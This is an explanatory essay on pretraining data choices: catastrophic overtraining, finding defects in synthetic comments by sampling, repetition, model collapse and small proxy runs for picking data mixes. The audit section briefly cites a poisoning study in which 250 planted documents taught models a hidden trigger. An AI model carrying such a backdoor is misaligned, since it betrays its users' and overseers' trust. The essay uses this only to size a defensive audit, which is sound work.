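The gap closed because the document-trained model lost about 25 points while the other model gained 11. The gain came from training on unrelated instructions, perhaps because this made the model better at answering questions in general. The final tie therefore shows that the documents had lost their advantage over questions and answers, but they may still have had some effect. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a control trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents increased compassion towards people relative to this control, and the difference was still significant after instruction tuning.

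They suggest that the order of training may explain why their effect faded while the one in Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models lasted. In the main comparison, they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before the model became one. But Tice and colleagues also used at least 500 million tokens of documents and no LoRA, while their own study used about 5 million tokens and LoRA. Nobody has yet varied the order while keeping the rest the same.

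The hypothetical pilot is much closer to the smaller study. If its effect disappears after further training on a few thousand ordinary instructions, the team will have learned that the effect of a small amount of data added late in training is fragile. It still won't know whether the effect of 11 million comments in pretraining would disappear too.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

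The amount of pretraining can also change how a model responds to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. The base model improved steadily as pretraining continued. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion. It was only about as good as the one from 1.5 trillion.

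They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. To show this, they pretrained very small models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

A standard approximation shows why. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so if fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on pretraining text rises by about

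increase in loss ≈ ½ × (length of Δ)² × curvature in the direction of Δ

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the low point. Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a loss of 2.50 and fine-tuning adds 0.04. A later checkpoint has a lower loss, 2.47, but twice the curvature, so moving the weights the same distance adds 0.08. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint has a loss of 2.54 and the later one 2.55.

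Springer and colleagues also worked out where the turning point comes in a simplified linear network, which learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. If the network has d dimensions and the noise has size γ, learning a feature of strength σ changes the expected loss after noise by about

σ × (2dγ² − σ)

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Noise adds some loss for each feature learned, and the weak features learned late in training don't improve predictions enough to make up for it.

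The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because a larger model needs more training before it reaches the turning point. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-7B had reached only about 430. The experiments don't establish that this ratio determines when the decline begins. If it does, K2-Horizon's 7B model would be in the risky range at about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and the alignment pretraining models, at about 80, would be far below it.

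The falling learning rate may be the cause, however, rather than the token count. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate decayed, so the later ones had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay makes models sensitive. In simple forms of gradient descent, a learning rate of η tends to keep the sharpest curvature near 2/η, because the steps would overshoot if the curvature were sharper. Halving the learning rate therefore lets the weights settle where the curvature is twice as sharp.

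The rule doesn't transfer exactly to language models, but Rofin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Estimated sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, the loss of general ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

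The small controlled runs by Springer and colleagues are some evidence against this explanation, because every model finished with a learning rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. But a longer run with a gradually falling rate also spends more steps at low rates, so these runs don't fully separate the two causes.

A team planning a run can reduce the problem by changing the training recipe. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models trained in the standard way became more sensitive with more tokens. They then tried an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.5 if it had been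 pretrained with the standard method and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with the alternative.

Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also helped, even when they made the base model worse. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5% gave the best results after fine-tuning. In a larger test, Watts and colleagues used the alternative optimiser only for 50 billion tokens of midtraining on a 1-billion-parameter model. This reduced forgetting by 31% when they later fine-tuned the model on mathematics.

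### What a pilot on a finished model cannot show

A released base model has usually been through the whole learning-rate decay, so the invented pilot probably starts from weights that are unusually easy to disturb. Both the intended effect of its 300 comments and their side effects, such as stray remarks about harm in a recipe, might be larger than they would be in the middle of pretraining. Repeating the pilot on an early checkpoint doesn't isolate the role of prior knowledge, because the early model also differs in sharpness. Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate would give some idea of how much this sensitivity matters. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, even when they fitted the new data equally well.

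The team could also put its pilot model through ordinary post-training. This would show whether the effect of comments added late survives, which is useful if the team might settle for adding them late. It would not show what post-training does to a model that had the comments from the beginning. In the alignment pretraining experiment, that difference in timing and amount determined whether documents about misaligned AIs left the finished model better or worse than the baseline. Fine-tuning a finished model could not have revealed this, because the model has already formed the representations that early documents would have changed.

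## Finding data defects that a small sample hides

Any plan for the dose and timing of the comments assumes that the comments in the full corpus will be as good as those in the pilot. People can check every comment in the pilot, but not the 11 million that a language model will write for the full run. Suppose the team has the model write 15 million instead, so it can discard some.

### What a clean sample of 300 rules out

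Suppose one comment in 1,000 has a serious defect, such as blaming the tenant for what the landlord did. The probability that a random sample of 300 contains no such comment is

(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 0.74

The team would probably find nothing wrong, yet the 15 million comments would include about 15,000 defective ones.

The team can also use a clean sample to calculate the highest plausible defect rate. If r is the defect rate at which a sample of 300 comments would be clean only 5% of the time, then (1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r is just under 1%. The full set could therefore still contain nearly 150,000 defective comments. The upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Reading 3,000 comments and finding no defects would lower it to 0.1%, but would take ten working days.

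Some defects can matter at far lower rates. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to teach their models a trigger. Among 15 million comments, 250 would be one in 60,000, and the team would have to read about 180,000 comments for a 95% chance of finding a planted one.

This arithmetic only works for a random sample of the finished comments. It doesn't apply to the pilot's documents if people wrote them or picked the best ones, or to the first 300 comments in the output file, which may all come from the same website.

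Reading a sample is still worthwhile, since 300 comments have a 95% chance of including at least one with a defect that affects one comment in 100. The K2 team found that looking at randomly chosen documents was one of its most valuable practices, and built a tool for it. But some of the worst defects are hard to see even when you are looking at the affected documents.

### 2.3 million sessions in one directory

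The K2 team built coding tasks from changes developers had made to public software projects. A language model worked on each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the project, while the team recorded its reasoning and commands. This produced 2.3 million sessions, or 70 billion tokens, for midtraining. The team deliberately varied the tasks, using five levels of hints, several writing styles, and instructions that asked the model to check its work to different degrees. But every sandbox kept the project in the same directory, /workspace.

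According to *K2-Horizon*, the trained model kept looking for /workspace in evaluations that stored the project elsewhere. Tasks that didn't state the directory took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%.

Each session was correct by itself. The project really was in /workspace, so a reviewer had no reason to object when the model went there. The problem was that every session used /workspace. The model could lower its loss by learning the path, and training put little pressure on it to learn to check where it was. Removing bad sessions would not have fixed this, because the fault didn't make any one session bad. Nor would deleting 90% of the sessions at random, because all the remaining ones would still have used /workspace.

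A small sample is good for finding this kind of fault if someone counts how many sessions share it. All 300 sessions in a random sample would have used /workspace, which is strong evidence that at least 99% of the full set did too. A reader who judges each session separately can easily miss the pattern. The fault could also go unnoticed in a pilot, because always using /workspace does no harm when the test uses the same directory.

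To fix this, the team used a version of the sessions with varied directories, starting in the fourth stage of midtraining. Guessing one path then no longer worked. A program also inserted a turn in which the model checks which directory it is in, as an example of what to do instead.

The comments could have the same problem. Siding with the tenant may be right in every story the team reads, but if the comments do so in all the stories about deposits, the model may learn that tenants are always right.

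### Patterns that show up in counts

The K2 team's generators introduced recurring phrases into the synthetic data. The model that wrote the programming tasks ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji, and the team removed this. In one snapshot of the data, 9.2% of examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level, although nothing in them had asked for one. A random sample of 300 would contain about 28 of these examples, and a reader might dismiss each mention as odd wording. Training on them would teach a model to react to instructions that its user never gave.

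A selection rule can make a minor pattern dominant. Only 4% of the K2 team's mathematics problems were about prime numbers or prime factors. But when the team used solution length to select the hardest problems, more than half of the 8.1 million selected were about whether a large number was prime. The team removed those problems and kept 3.6 million. The invented team could make a similar mistake if it chose the stories that a classifier rates highest for harm and most of them were court reports.

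Some faults show up only when a program compares different parts of a document. In one coding session, the model repeated a useless command 819 times. It wrote new reasoning on every turn, so checks of individual turns found nothing wrong. The team caught the session by checking whether the terminal's output ever changed.

### Repetition and memorisation

A generator that runs out of new material will repeat itself, and repeated text can do surprising damage to a model trained on it. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the other 10% from a small set of documents repeated many times. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the repeated set was 100 million tokens, 0.1%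 of the total, seen 100 times. It then performed about as well on new text as a model less than half its size.

Repeating a larger set fewer times did little damage, and so did repeating a tiny set many more times. The damage peaked in between, where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, so developers can treat that drop in loss as a warning sign. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can memorise the repeated text at this point, but only by using much of its capacity.

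A small proxy run can miss the damage from repeated training text. When text was repeated about 120 times, models of up to 100 million parameters performed almost as well as the usual scaling law predicted, but larger models did much worse than predicted. The average loss can also understate the damage. When repeated text made up 3% of the tokens, the loss on new text rose by at most as much as it would if the model were 15% smaller. But on a copying test, in which the same paragraph appeared 11 times in a row, some models did no better than a model a third of their size trained without repeated text.

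Fine-tuning made the models forget the repeated text, but they still performed worse than models pretrained on unique text and then fine-tuned the same way.

These experiments used far fewer tokens than current runs. Hernandez and colleagues expected longer training to reduce the damage, since it can carry a model past the peak. Another concern is that different documents may act as repeats in a large model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that documents produce. In small models, documents with similar gradients tended to share words. As models became more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations of each other, acted increasingly like exact copies.

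Kazdan and colleagues also pretrained models on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The shortage of unique documents raised the loss slightly for small models and much more for larger ones, so a forecast based on the small models would have underestimated the loss of the larger ones. A team could therefore remove every exact duplicate and still have too little variety for a large model.

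A sample of 300 is especially bad at revealing this. Suppose the generator has only 100,000 different points to make and chooses among them at random, in new words each time. In a sample of n comments, the expected number of pairs that make the same point is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 ÷ 100,000

A sample of 300 comments contains on average 0.45 pairs that make the same point, and there is a 64% chance that it contains none, even though each point appears about 150 times in the full set. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 45 such pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Finding them takes a program, since 4.5 million pairs are too many to compare by eye.

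Repetition also encourages memorisation, where the model learns to reproduce a particular comment instead of applying its lesson to new stories. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise text repeated a given number of times less well when the corpus is larger, so dilution helps somewhat. To check for memorisation, the team can compare the loss on training comments with the loss on held-back comments. A large gap suggests memorisation, but a small one is reassuring only if the held-back comments make different points, because a model that has memorised the generator's most common arguments will also predict new copies of them well.

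### Model collapse and the case against it

Even a varied set of comments will differ from what people would have written. Model collapse is the loss of performance that can follow when models train on text from other models. How serious it is depends a lot on the set-up.

The original worry was about repeated cycles in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. Repeatedly estimating an average shows how errors accumulate. A researcher measures the heights of 100 people, calculates the average, and generates 100 artificial heights around it. She then calculates a new average from the artificial heights alone, and repeats the process. Each round adds a new sampling error, so if the first estimate has variance V, the variance after k rounds is k × V, which grows without limit.

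Now suppose she keeps all the earlier heights and adds 100 artificial ones each time. In round k, the new batch is only 1/k of the data, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance:

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The total never exceeds 1.65 V, however many rounds she does. The infinite sum is π²/6, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), which studies this way of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that collapse doesn't occur when developers add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the real share of the total can shrink toward zero without collapse, because keeping that share fixed is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary.

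Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, come to a more pessimistic conclusion about a single round of training on mixed data. They analyse linear regression and find that, with plenty of data,

error on real data ≈ σ² × d ÷ n + p² × c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input features, σ² is the noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers differ from the real ones. More data shrinks the first part of the error but not the second, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers this remaining error, but eliminating it requires giving them zero weight.

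Dohmatob and colleagues warn that a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse, but in their formula collapse can mean a very low error floor. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001. The rest of the error is 100 times larger than the floor at 10,000 examples and falls to the same level only at a million. The floor grows with the square of the share, so a 50% share gives a floor of 0.25, which is 2,500 times higher.

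The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the generator. In the height example, the only bias in the artificial heights comes from error in the initial estimate, which would shrink if more people were measured at the start. In the regression, the synthetic answers are off by the same amount no matter how much data there is.

| Set-up | What happens to the error | What the result depends on |
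|---|---|---|
| Each model trains only on the previous model's output | Grows with every round | No real data after the first round |
| Each round adds synthetic data to everything before it | Stays bounded | Keeping the original data, and a generator without a lasting bias |
| One round of training on a fixed mixture | Falls, then levels off | A generator bias that more data doesn't reduce |

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models with 124 to 204 million parameters on simple children's stories. Adding stories generated by a small model slowed the improvement from further training. They predicted, but did not show, that the loss would eventually level off. A larger language model wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment is weak evidence about how human and synthetic text differ.

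Large amounts of synthetic text needn't ruin a model. K2-Horizon's 7B model trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, in a web-heavy mix that the K2 team chose with the help of small runs. It still beat open models of similar size on most of the team's benchmarks. This doesn't refute the regression result, because there was no matching model trained on human text alone. The benchmarks also mostly measure skills the synthetic text was designed to teach, such as mathematics and coding, rather than how well the model predicts human writing.

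The K2 team didn't check most of its synthetic solutions for correctness. It argued that a wrong answer adds only a few bad tokens to a document with thousands of useful ones, and that strict checking would reduce variety. It did remove faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops. This argument works for scattered mistakes, but not for a bias that points the same way in every document, as /workspace did. It's also less convincing for the comments, because the judgment is all they teach.

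The invented team plans one round of generation and will keep all its human text, so it needn't worry about errors that grow with every round. At 1% of the corpus, the generated comments should also do little harm to the model's predictions in general. But they may supply most of the corpus's explicit judgments about deposits and nursing mistakes, and the model could then pick up most of the generator's biases on those subjects.

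### An audit of the comments

The cheapest time to find a fault is before the model has written 15 million comments. The team can start with a few hundred unusual source documents, about 50 of each kind. These might include:

- stories in which the landlord was right to keep the deposit
- recipes and tables that describe nobody's conduct
- satire
- text that breaks off halfway
- pages that contain instructions to the reader.

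A generator that invents a victim when given a recipe will do so thousands of times in the full corpus. The team should fix the prompt or change the selection rule to skip such pages, then rerun the generator on the same documents.

Once the comments exist, the team should sample them by source type instead of purely at random. Suppose there are ten types, and court records make up 0.5% of the documents. If 20% of the comments on court records are defective and no others are, the overall defect rate is one in 1,000. A random sample of 300 comments then has a 26% chance of including a defective one, while a stratified sample of 30 comments from each type has a 99.9% chance.

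Sampling each type of comment separately works only if the defects cluster in a type that the team thought to separate. The team should also stratify by prompt version and production batch, since a software bug may affect only one version or batch. If thirty comments from a type are all clean, the defect rate for that type could still be near 10%, so the largest types need bigger samples. To estimate the overall defect rate, the team must weight each type's rate by its share of the full dataset.

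A program can then count what repeats across the whole set: exact duplicates, first and last sentences, names, places, verdicts, and which party the comment supports. Comparing the counts with human-written commentary helps show which patterns are unnatural. The K2 team measured how well its synthetic documents compressed together, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. Documents from an early version of one pipeline compressed noticeably better than natural text. After the team added retrieved source documents and more varied prompts, the difference nearly disappeared. Finding comments that make the same point in different words requires a model that compares meanings.

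Removing duplicates can distort the data. In one of the K2 team's sets of writing tasks, about half the tasks had only a single requirement, such as a word limit. These tasks often repeated one another, so deduplication reduced their share of the set to 22%. A team should therefore repeat its counts after every filter.

For defects that take some judgment to recognise, the team can use a classifier, but it has to know the classifier's error rates. Suppose it catches 90% of defective comments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

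| | Defective | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15,000 | 14,985,000 |
| Flagged | 13,500 | 149,850 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | 14,835,150 |

Only about 8% of the flagged comments are defective, so the flag rate of 1.09% is a poor estimate of the 0.1% defect rate. Correcting for false alarms is difficult, because even a sample of 1,000 hand-checked good comments would give the false-alarm rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points.

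The classifier is much more useful for deciding what to read. A random 300 of the flagged comments would contain about 25 defective ones, whereas a random 300 from the whole set would probably contain none. The team could also discard every flagged comment, since it has 4 million to spare. That would leave 1,500 defects, or about one in 10,000 comments. The team should first check that the false alarms aren't concentrated in one subject, such as violent crime, which would then nearly vanish from the data.

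The team can measure how many defects the classifier catches by planting a few hundred known ones among good comments. The K2 team keeps a permanent collection of bad examples that earlier checks missed, along with good examples that look suspicious. After each change to its rules, it confirms that the checks still reject the bad examples and accept the good ones. Its quality checks reject faulty examples without repairing them, because a silent repair would hide the broken generator from the person responsible for it.

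Finally, the team should fine-tune a model on a few thousand comments from the finished set and test it on cases that break the patterns the team counted. If nearly every comment supports the tenant, the test should include stories in which the tenant is at fault. If every comment comes at the end of a document, the test should include requests for a judgment in the middle of a conversation. The K2 team discovered its directory fault only when an evaluation put the project in a different location.

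## Using small pretraining runs to predict a large one

After the audit, the invented team has clean comments but still has to decide whether they should make up 0.3%, 1% or 3% of the training text. At 20,000 H100-hours per run, it can't train a full model on each version. The usual solution is to train a small model from random weights on each version, rank the versions by how well those models do, and use the top-ranked one for the large run.

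These proxy runs avoid several weaknesses of the fine-tuning pilot. They start from random weights and train on ordinary text that includes the comments at their planned share. They differ from the full run mainly in model size and training length.

Small pretraining runs also take little compute. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 80 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 150-million-parameter proxy would train on 12 billion tokens and use about 1/2,100 of the large run's compute, or 9.5 H100-hours. The actual number of hours would probably be higher, since small models rarely use the hardware as fully.

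The danger is that the candidates' curves cross somewhere between the small size and the large one. Suppose the loss on two corpora follows these invented formulas, where s is the model's size in units of 100 million parameters:

loss on A = 1.80 + 1.20 × s^(−0.3)

loss on B = 1.95 + 0.95 × s^(−0.3)

| | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| Corpus B | 2.90 | 2.43 | 2.19 |

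Corpus B performs better at 100 million parameters, but the curves cross at about 550 million and corpus A performs better above that size, a change called a rank reversal. Repeating the smallest runs with more seeds would only make the team more confident in B, which is the wrong choice for the large run.

### When small rankings hold

Small models often respond to training data in the same way as larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small proxy models and a 760-million-parameter model on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by automatic selection. They compared the models' losses on six test sets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy, which used 175 times less compute, were generally highly correlated with the large model's. With a 40-million-parameter proxy, which used 370 times less compute,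 the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

On two tasks, the proxies answered no better than chance, but their losses still tracked the large model's. A small model can therefore be useful for comparing corpora even if it can't yet do the task.

Even a very simple formula can carry over from small models to larger ones. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted one to 512 data mixtures at the 1-million-parameter scale. In the formula, each ingredient contributes to the result in proportion to its share, with no interactions between ingredients. It recovered most of the ordering of new mixtures at 60 million and 1 billion parameters.

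High correlation across very different datasets doesn't guarantee the right choice between two similar ones. Testing that requires training the losing candidates at full size too, which developers seldom do. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. Rankings at 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so about 60 of the choices were wrong.

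Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at a single size, even though a curve can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another. The observed trends often crossed, but true crossings were hard to tell from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora.

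Small runs predict the winner best when the candidates' scores are far apart and vary little between seeds. Both conditions depend on the measure used. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was nearly useless for choosing a corpus, but choosing by the average probability they gave to the correct answer gave the right corpus about 80% of the time. Switching to that probability didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. Loss on generic text isn't a safe substitute for benchmark scores, because *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that it correlates poorly with performance on actual tasks.

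The invented team's candidates differ in at most 3% of their tokens, so their general benchmark scores will be close. The team therefore shouldn't count on getting 80% of the choices right. It would do better to measure something the comments should change directly, such as the probability the model gives a considerate continuation of a new story.

### When the learning rate picks the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size, which is standard practice. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unfair because different data work best with different settings. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and another on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave the better model at one common learning rate, but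 the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

A single gradient step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient on the training data and g_val the gradient on the validation text, and let H hold the second derivatives of the validation loss, which describe its curvature. After one step with learning rate η,

change in validation loss ≈ −η × (g_val · g) + ½ × η² × (gᵀHg)

The first term is the benefit of the step, which is largest when the training data push the weights in the direction that helps on the validation text. The second is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate, so it hardly matters at very low rates but can determine the result at higher ones.

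Take two invented datasets. For A, g_val · g is 10 and gᵀHg is 40,000. For B, they are 8 and 10,000. The change in loss, in thousandths, is then:

| Learning rate | A | B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1.00 + 0.20 = −0.80 | −0.80 + 0.05 = −0.75 | A |
| 0.0003 | −3.00 + 1.80 = −1.20 | −2.40 + 0.45 = −1.95 | B |
| Best for each (0.00025 for A, 0.0008 for B) | −1.25 | −3.20 | B |

The ranking flips at a learning rate of about 0.00013.

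Tuning every proxy separately for its corpus would solve the problem, but it takes many runs. Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer runs: train all the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the overshooting term nearly vanishes. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each recipe. They then compared how the small and large models ranked the recipes, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with low rates for all three families of proxy they tried. In their main test, which used a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target, low rates gave a correlation above 0.95.

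The one-step formula explains the flips better than it explains why the remedy works. In the example above, a tiny learning rate would favour A, although B is much better when each dataset is used with its own best rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the remedy works for sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simple kind of network that is easier to analyse, but for language models the evidence is the measured correlations.

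That evidence covers only target models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each text once. The remedy may also suit the invented team poorly, because a proxy trained this gently will probably learn little beyond basic patterns in the text. Its loss may rank corpora well, but it would be hard to measure whether the comments make the proxy more considerate.

Wang and colleagues also object that the results in DataDecide may be specific to its fixed settings. This matters to a developer that will tune the large model's settings to its data, because it needs to know which corpus is best after tuning. The invented team doesn't have the budget to tune a 7-billion-parameter model separately for each corpus, so a comparison at fixed, sensible settings is closer to the decision it has to make.

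### Reversals measured at both sizes

Better tuning won't remove every reversal, because the best choice can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how often to repeat a scarce dataset of 100 million tokens that made up 80% of the training text. Extra passes over it also added generic text and lengthened the run.

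A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes over a collection of mathematical and scientific text than with 8. In an 80-million-parameter model, 8 passes did better by 0.10 nats. Wang and Kanamori trained 520-million-parameter models to test whether 8 passes would still be better at a larger size, and it was, by 0.52 nats. They repeated the comparison with new seeds, and 8 passes did better in all twelve paired runs, with half as much training. Hernandez and colleagues had similarly found that repeated text can harm larger models more than smaller ones.

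Their algebra shows why precise small runs are not enough. If option b leads option a by m at the small size, then

a's lead at the large size = (change in b's loss) − (change in a's loss) − m

where each change is from the small size to the large one. More seeds at the small size give a better estimate of m, but they reveal nothing about the two changes. Only runs at other sizes can do that.

Wang and Kanamori therefore ran each of seven repetition counts at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. For each count, they fitted a straight line to the gap between its loss and the best loss, plotted against the logarithm of model size. They extended the lines to the target size and kept the three most promising counts. They did this for a medical and a legal dataset, fixing both shortlists before training the larger models. Each shortlist contained the best of the seven counts at both 200 and 520 million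 parameters. At 520 million parameters, the best counts on the two shortlists beat the counts that had performed best at 80 million by 0.85 and 2.49 nats.

Keeping the top three from the 80-million-parameter runs worked less well, so the trend across sizes added useful information. Wang and Kanamori estimate that, across both datasets, testing only the shortlists at 520 million parameters would have used 66% less compute than testing all seven counts, even with the small runs included. The largest model was still small, and the scarce data made up a much larger share of the training text than the invented comments will.

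### K2-Horizon's choice of data mix

The K2 team faced a similar decision, with far more at stake, when choosing among three candidate data mixes for its main pretraining runs. The web-heavy mix was 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction-style data, the kind used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT-heavy mix was 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction-style data. The third had more mathematics.

In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the SFT-heavy mix averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks and led at every checkpoint the team evaluated. The web-heavy mix averaged 36.6, the lowest of the three mixes. The team still chose the web-heavy mix because they forecast that it would outperform the SFT-heavy mix in the production models.

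For each mix, the team trained 33 models with between 36 million and 1.5 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to their losses on several kinds of held-out text. It then used these laws to predict the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. It converted the predicted losses into benchmark scores using a regression fitted to checkpoints from earlier experiments, which had used models of up to 7 billion parameters and other data mixes.

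The SFT-heavy mix, which did best at 1.5 billion parameters, was predicted to do worst at 31.2 billion, with an average of 55.1, compared with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 56.7 for the mathematics-heavy one.

The reversal is plausible. *K2-Horizon* suggests that instruction-style and mathematical data help quickly but their benefit soon levels off, while broader web text helps more in larger models. Part of the SFT-heavy mix's early lead could also come from practice with the form of the test questions, as in the comparisons by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. That part of the lead should shrink once every model has had enough practice.

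But the forecast extrapolated far beyond the data. Its largest model, at 31.2 billion parameters, was about 20 times the size of the largest model used to fit the scaling laws, and its training length, 20 trillion tokens, was about 340 times that of the longest small run. *K2-Horizon* reports no run of either rejected mix at the target size, so the reversal remains a prediction. The finished models scored well, but that doesn't confirm the prediction, because nobody knows how they would have scored with another mix.

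The predicted order was the same at all three sizes, so a smaller run could have tested it. Training a 3.6-billion-parameter model on the SFT-heavy mix for 20 trillion tokens would have taken about a ninth of the compute of a 31.2-billion-parameter run. Using fewer tokens as well would have reduced the compute further, but the reversal might depend on training length as much as on model size.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

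A forecast like this depends on how well the scaling laws fit the small models. The usual form adds a cost for having too few parameters and a cost for having too little data to a floor that no amount of either can remove:

loss = floor + a ÷ parameters^b + c ÷ tokens^d

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how easily poor tuning can hide this pattern. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones, up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of training settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate it reliably. With 64, the law was clear but their estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate.

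Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At the smallest size, the chance that random tries all miss that range is 72% with 4 tries (0.921^4), 27% with 16, and 0.5% with 64. At 134 million parameters, it is 27% with just 4 tries. Developers who try a handful of settings at every size will therefore tend to underrate their smallest models most, which distorts the curve they want to extrapolate.

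Careful tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because the estimates of the floor varied widely. In the opening example, corpus A beats corpus B by 0.09 at 10 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 in either floor could reverse the result.

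The same problem came up when they compared two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The design that did worse in their runs appeared to overtake the other eventually if they gave each design its own floor, but not if they assumed a common one. They gave more weight to the range they had measured, and the weaker design was also harder to tune, which they counted against it.

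Lourie and colleagues also warn that their method is meant for research on models, where the training data stay the same. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, so a researcher can work on improving a model's loss without predicting its score on each task. This no longer holds when the data change. The invented comments could lower the loss on moral commentary without making the model's answers more considerate, or could improve its answers while slightly raising the loss on everything else. They suggest that research on data will probably need other techniques, especially since some task scores don't follow a smooth trend.

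### A gain that shrinks, or a tuning error

Work on optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, shows how hard it can be to tell a shrinking effect from a badly tuned experiment. Researchers had claimed that several new optimisers trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care and found that many of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

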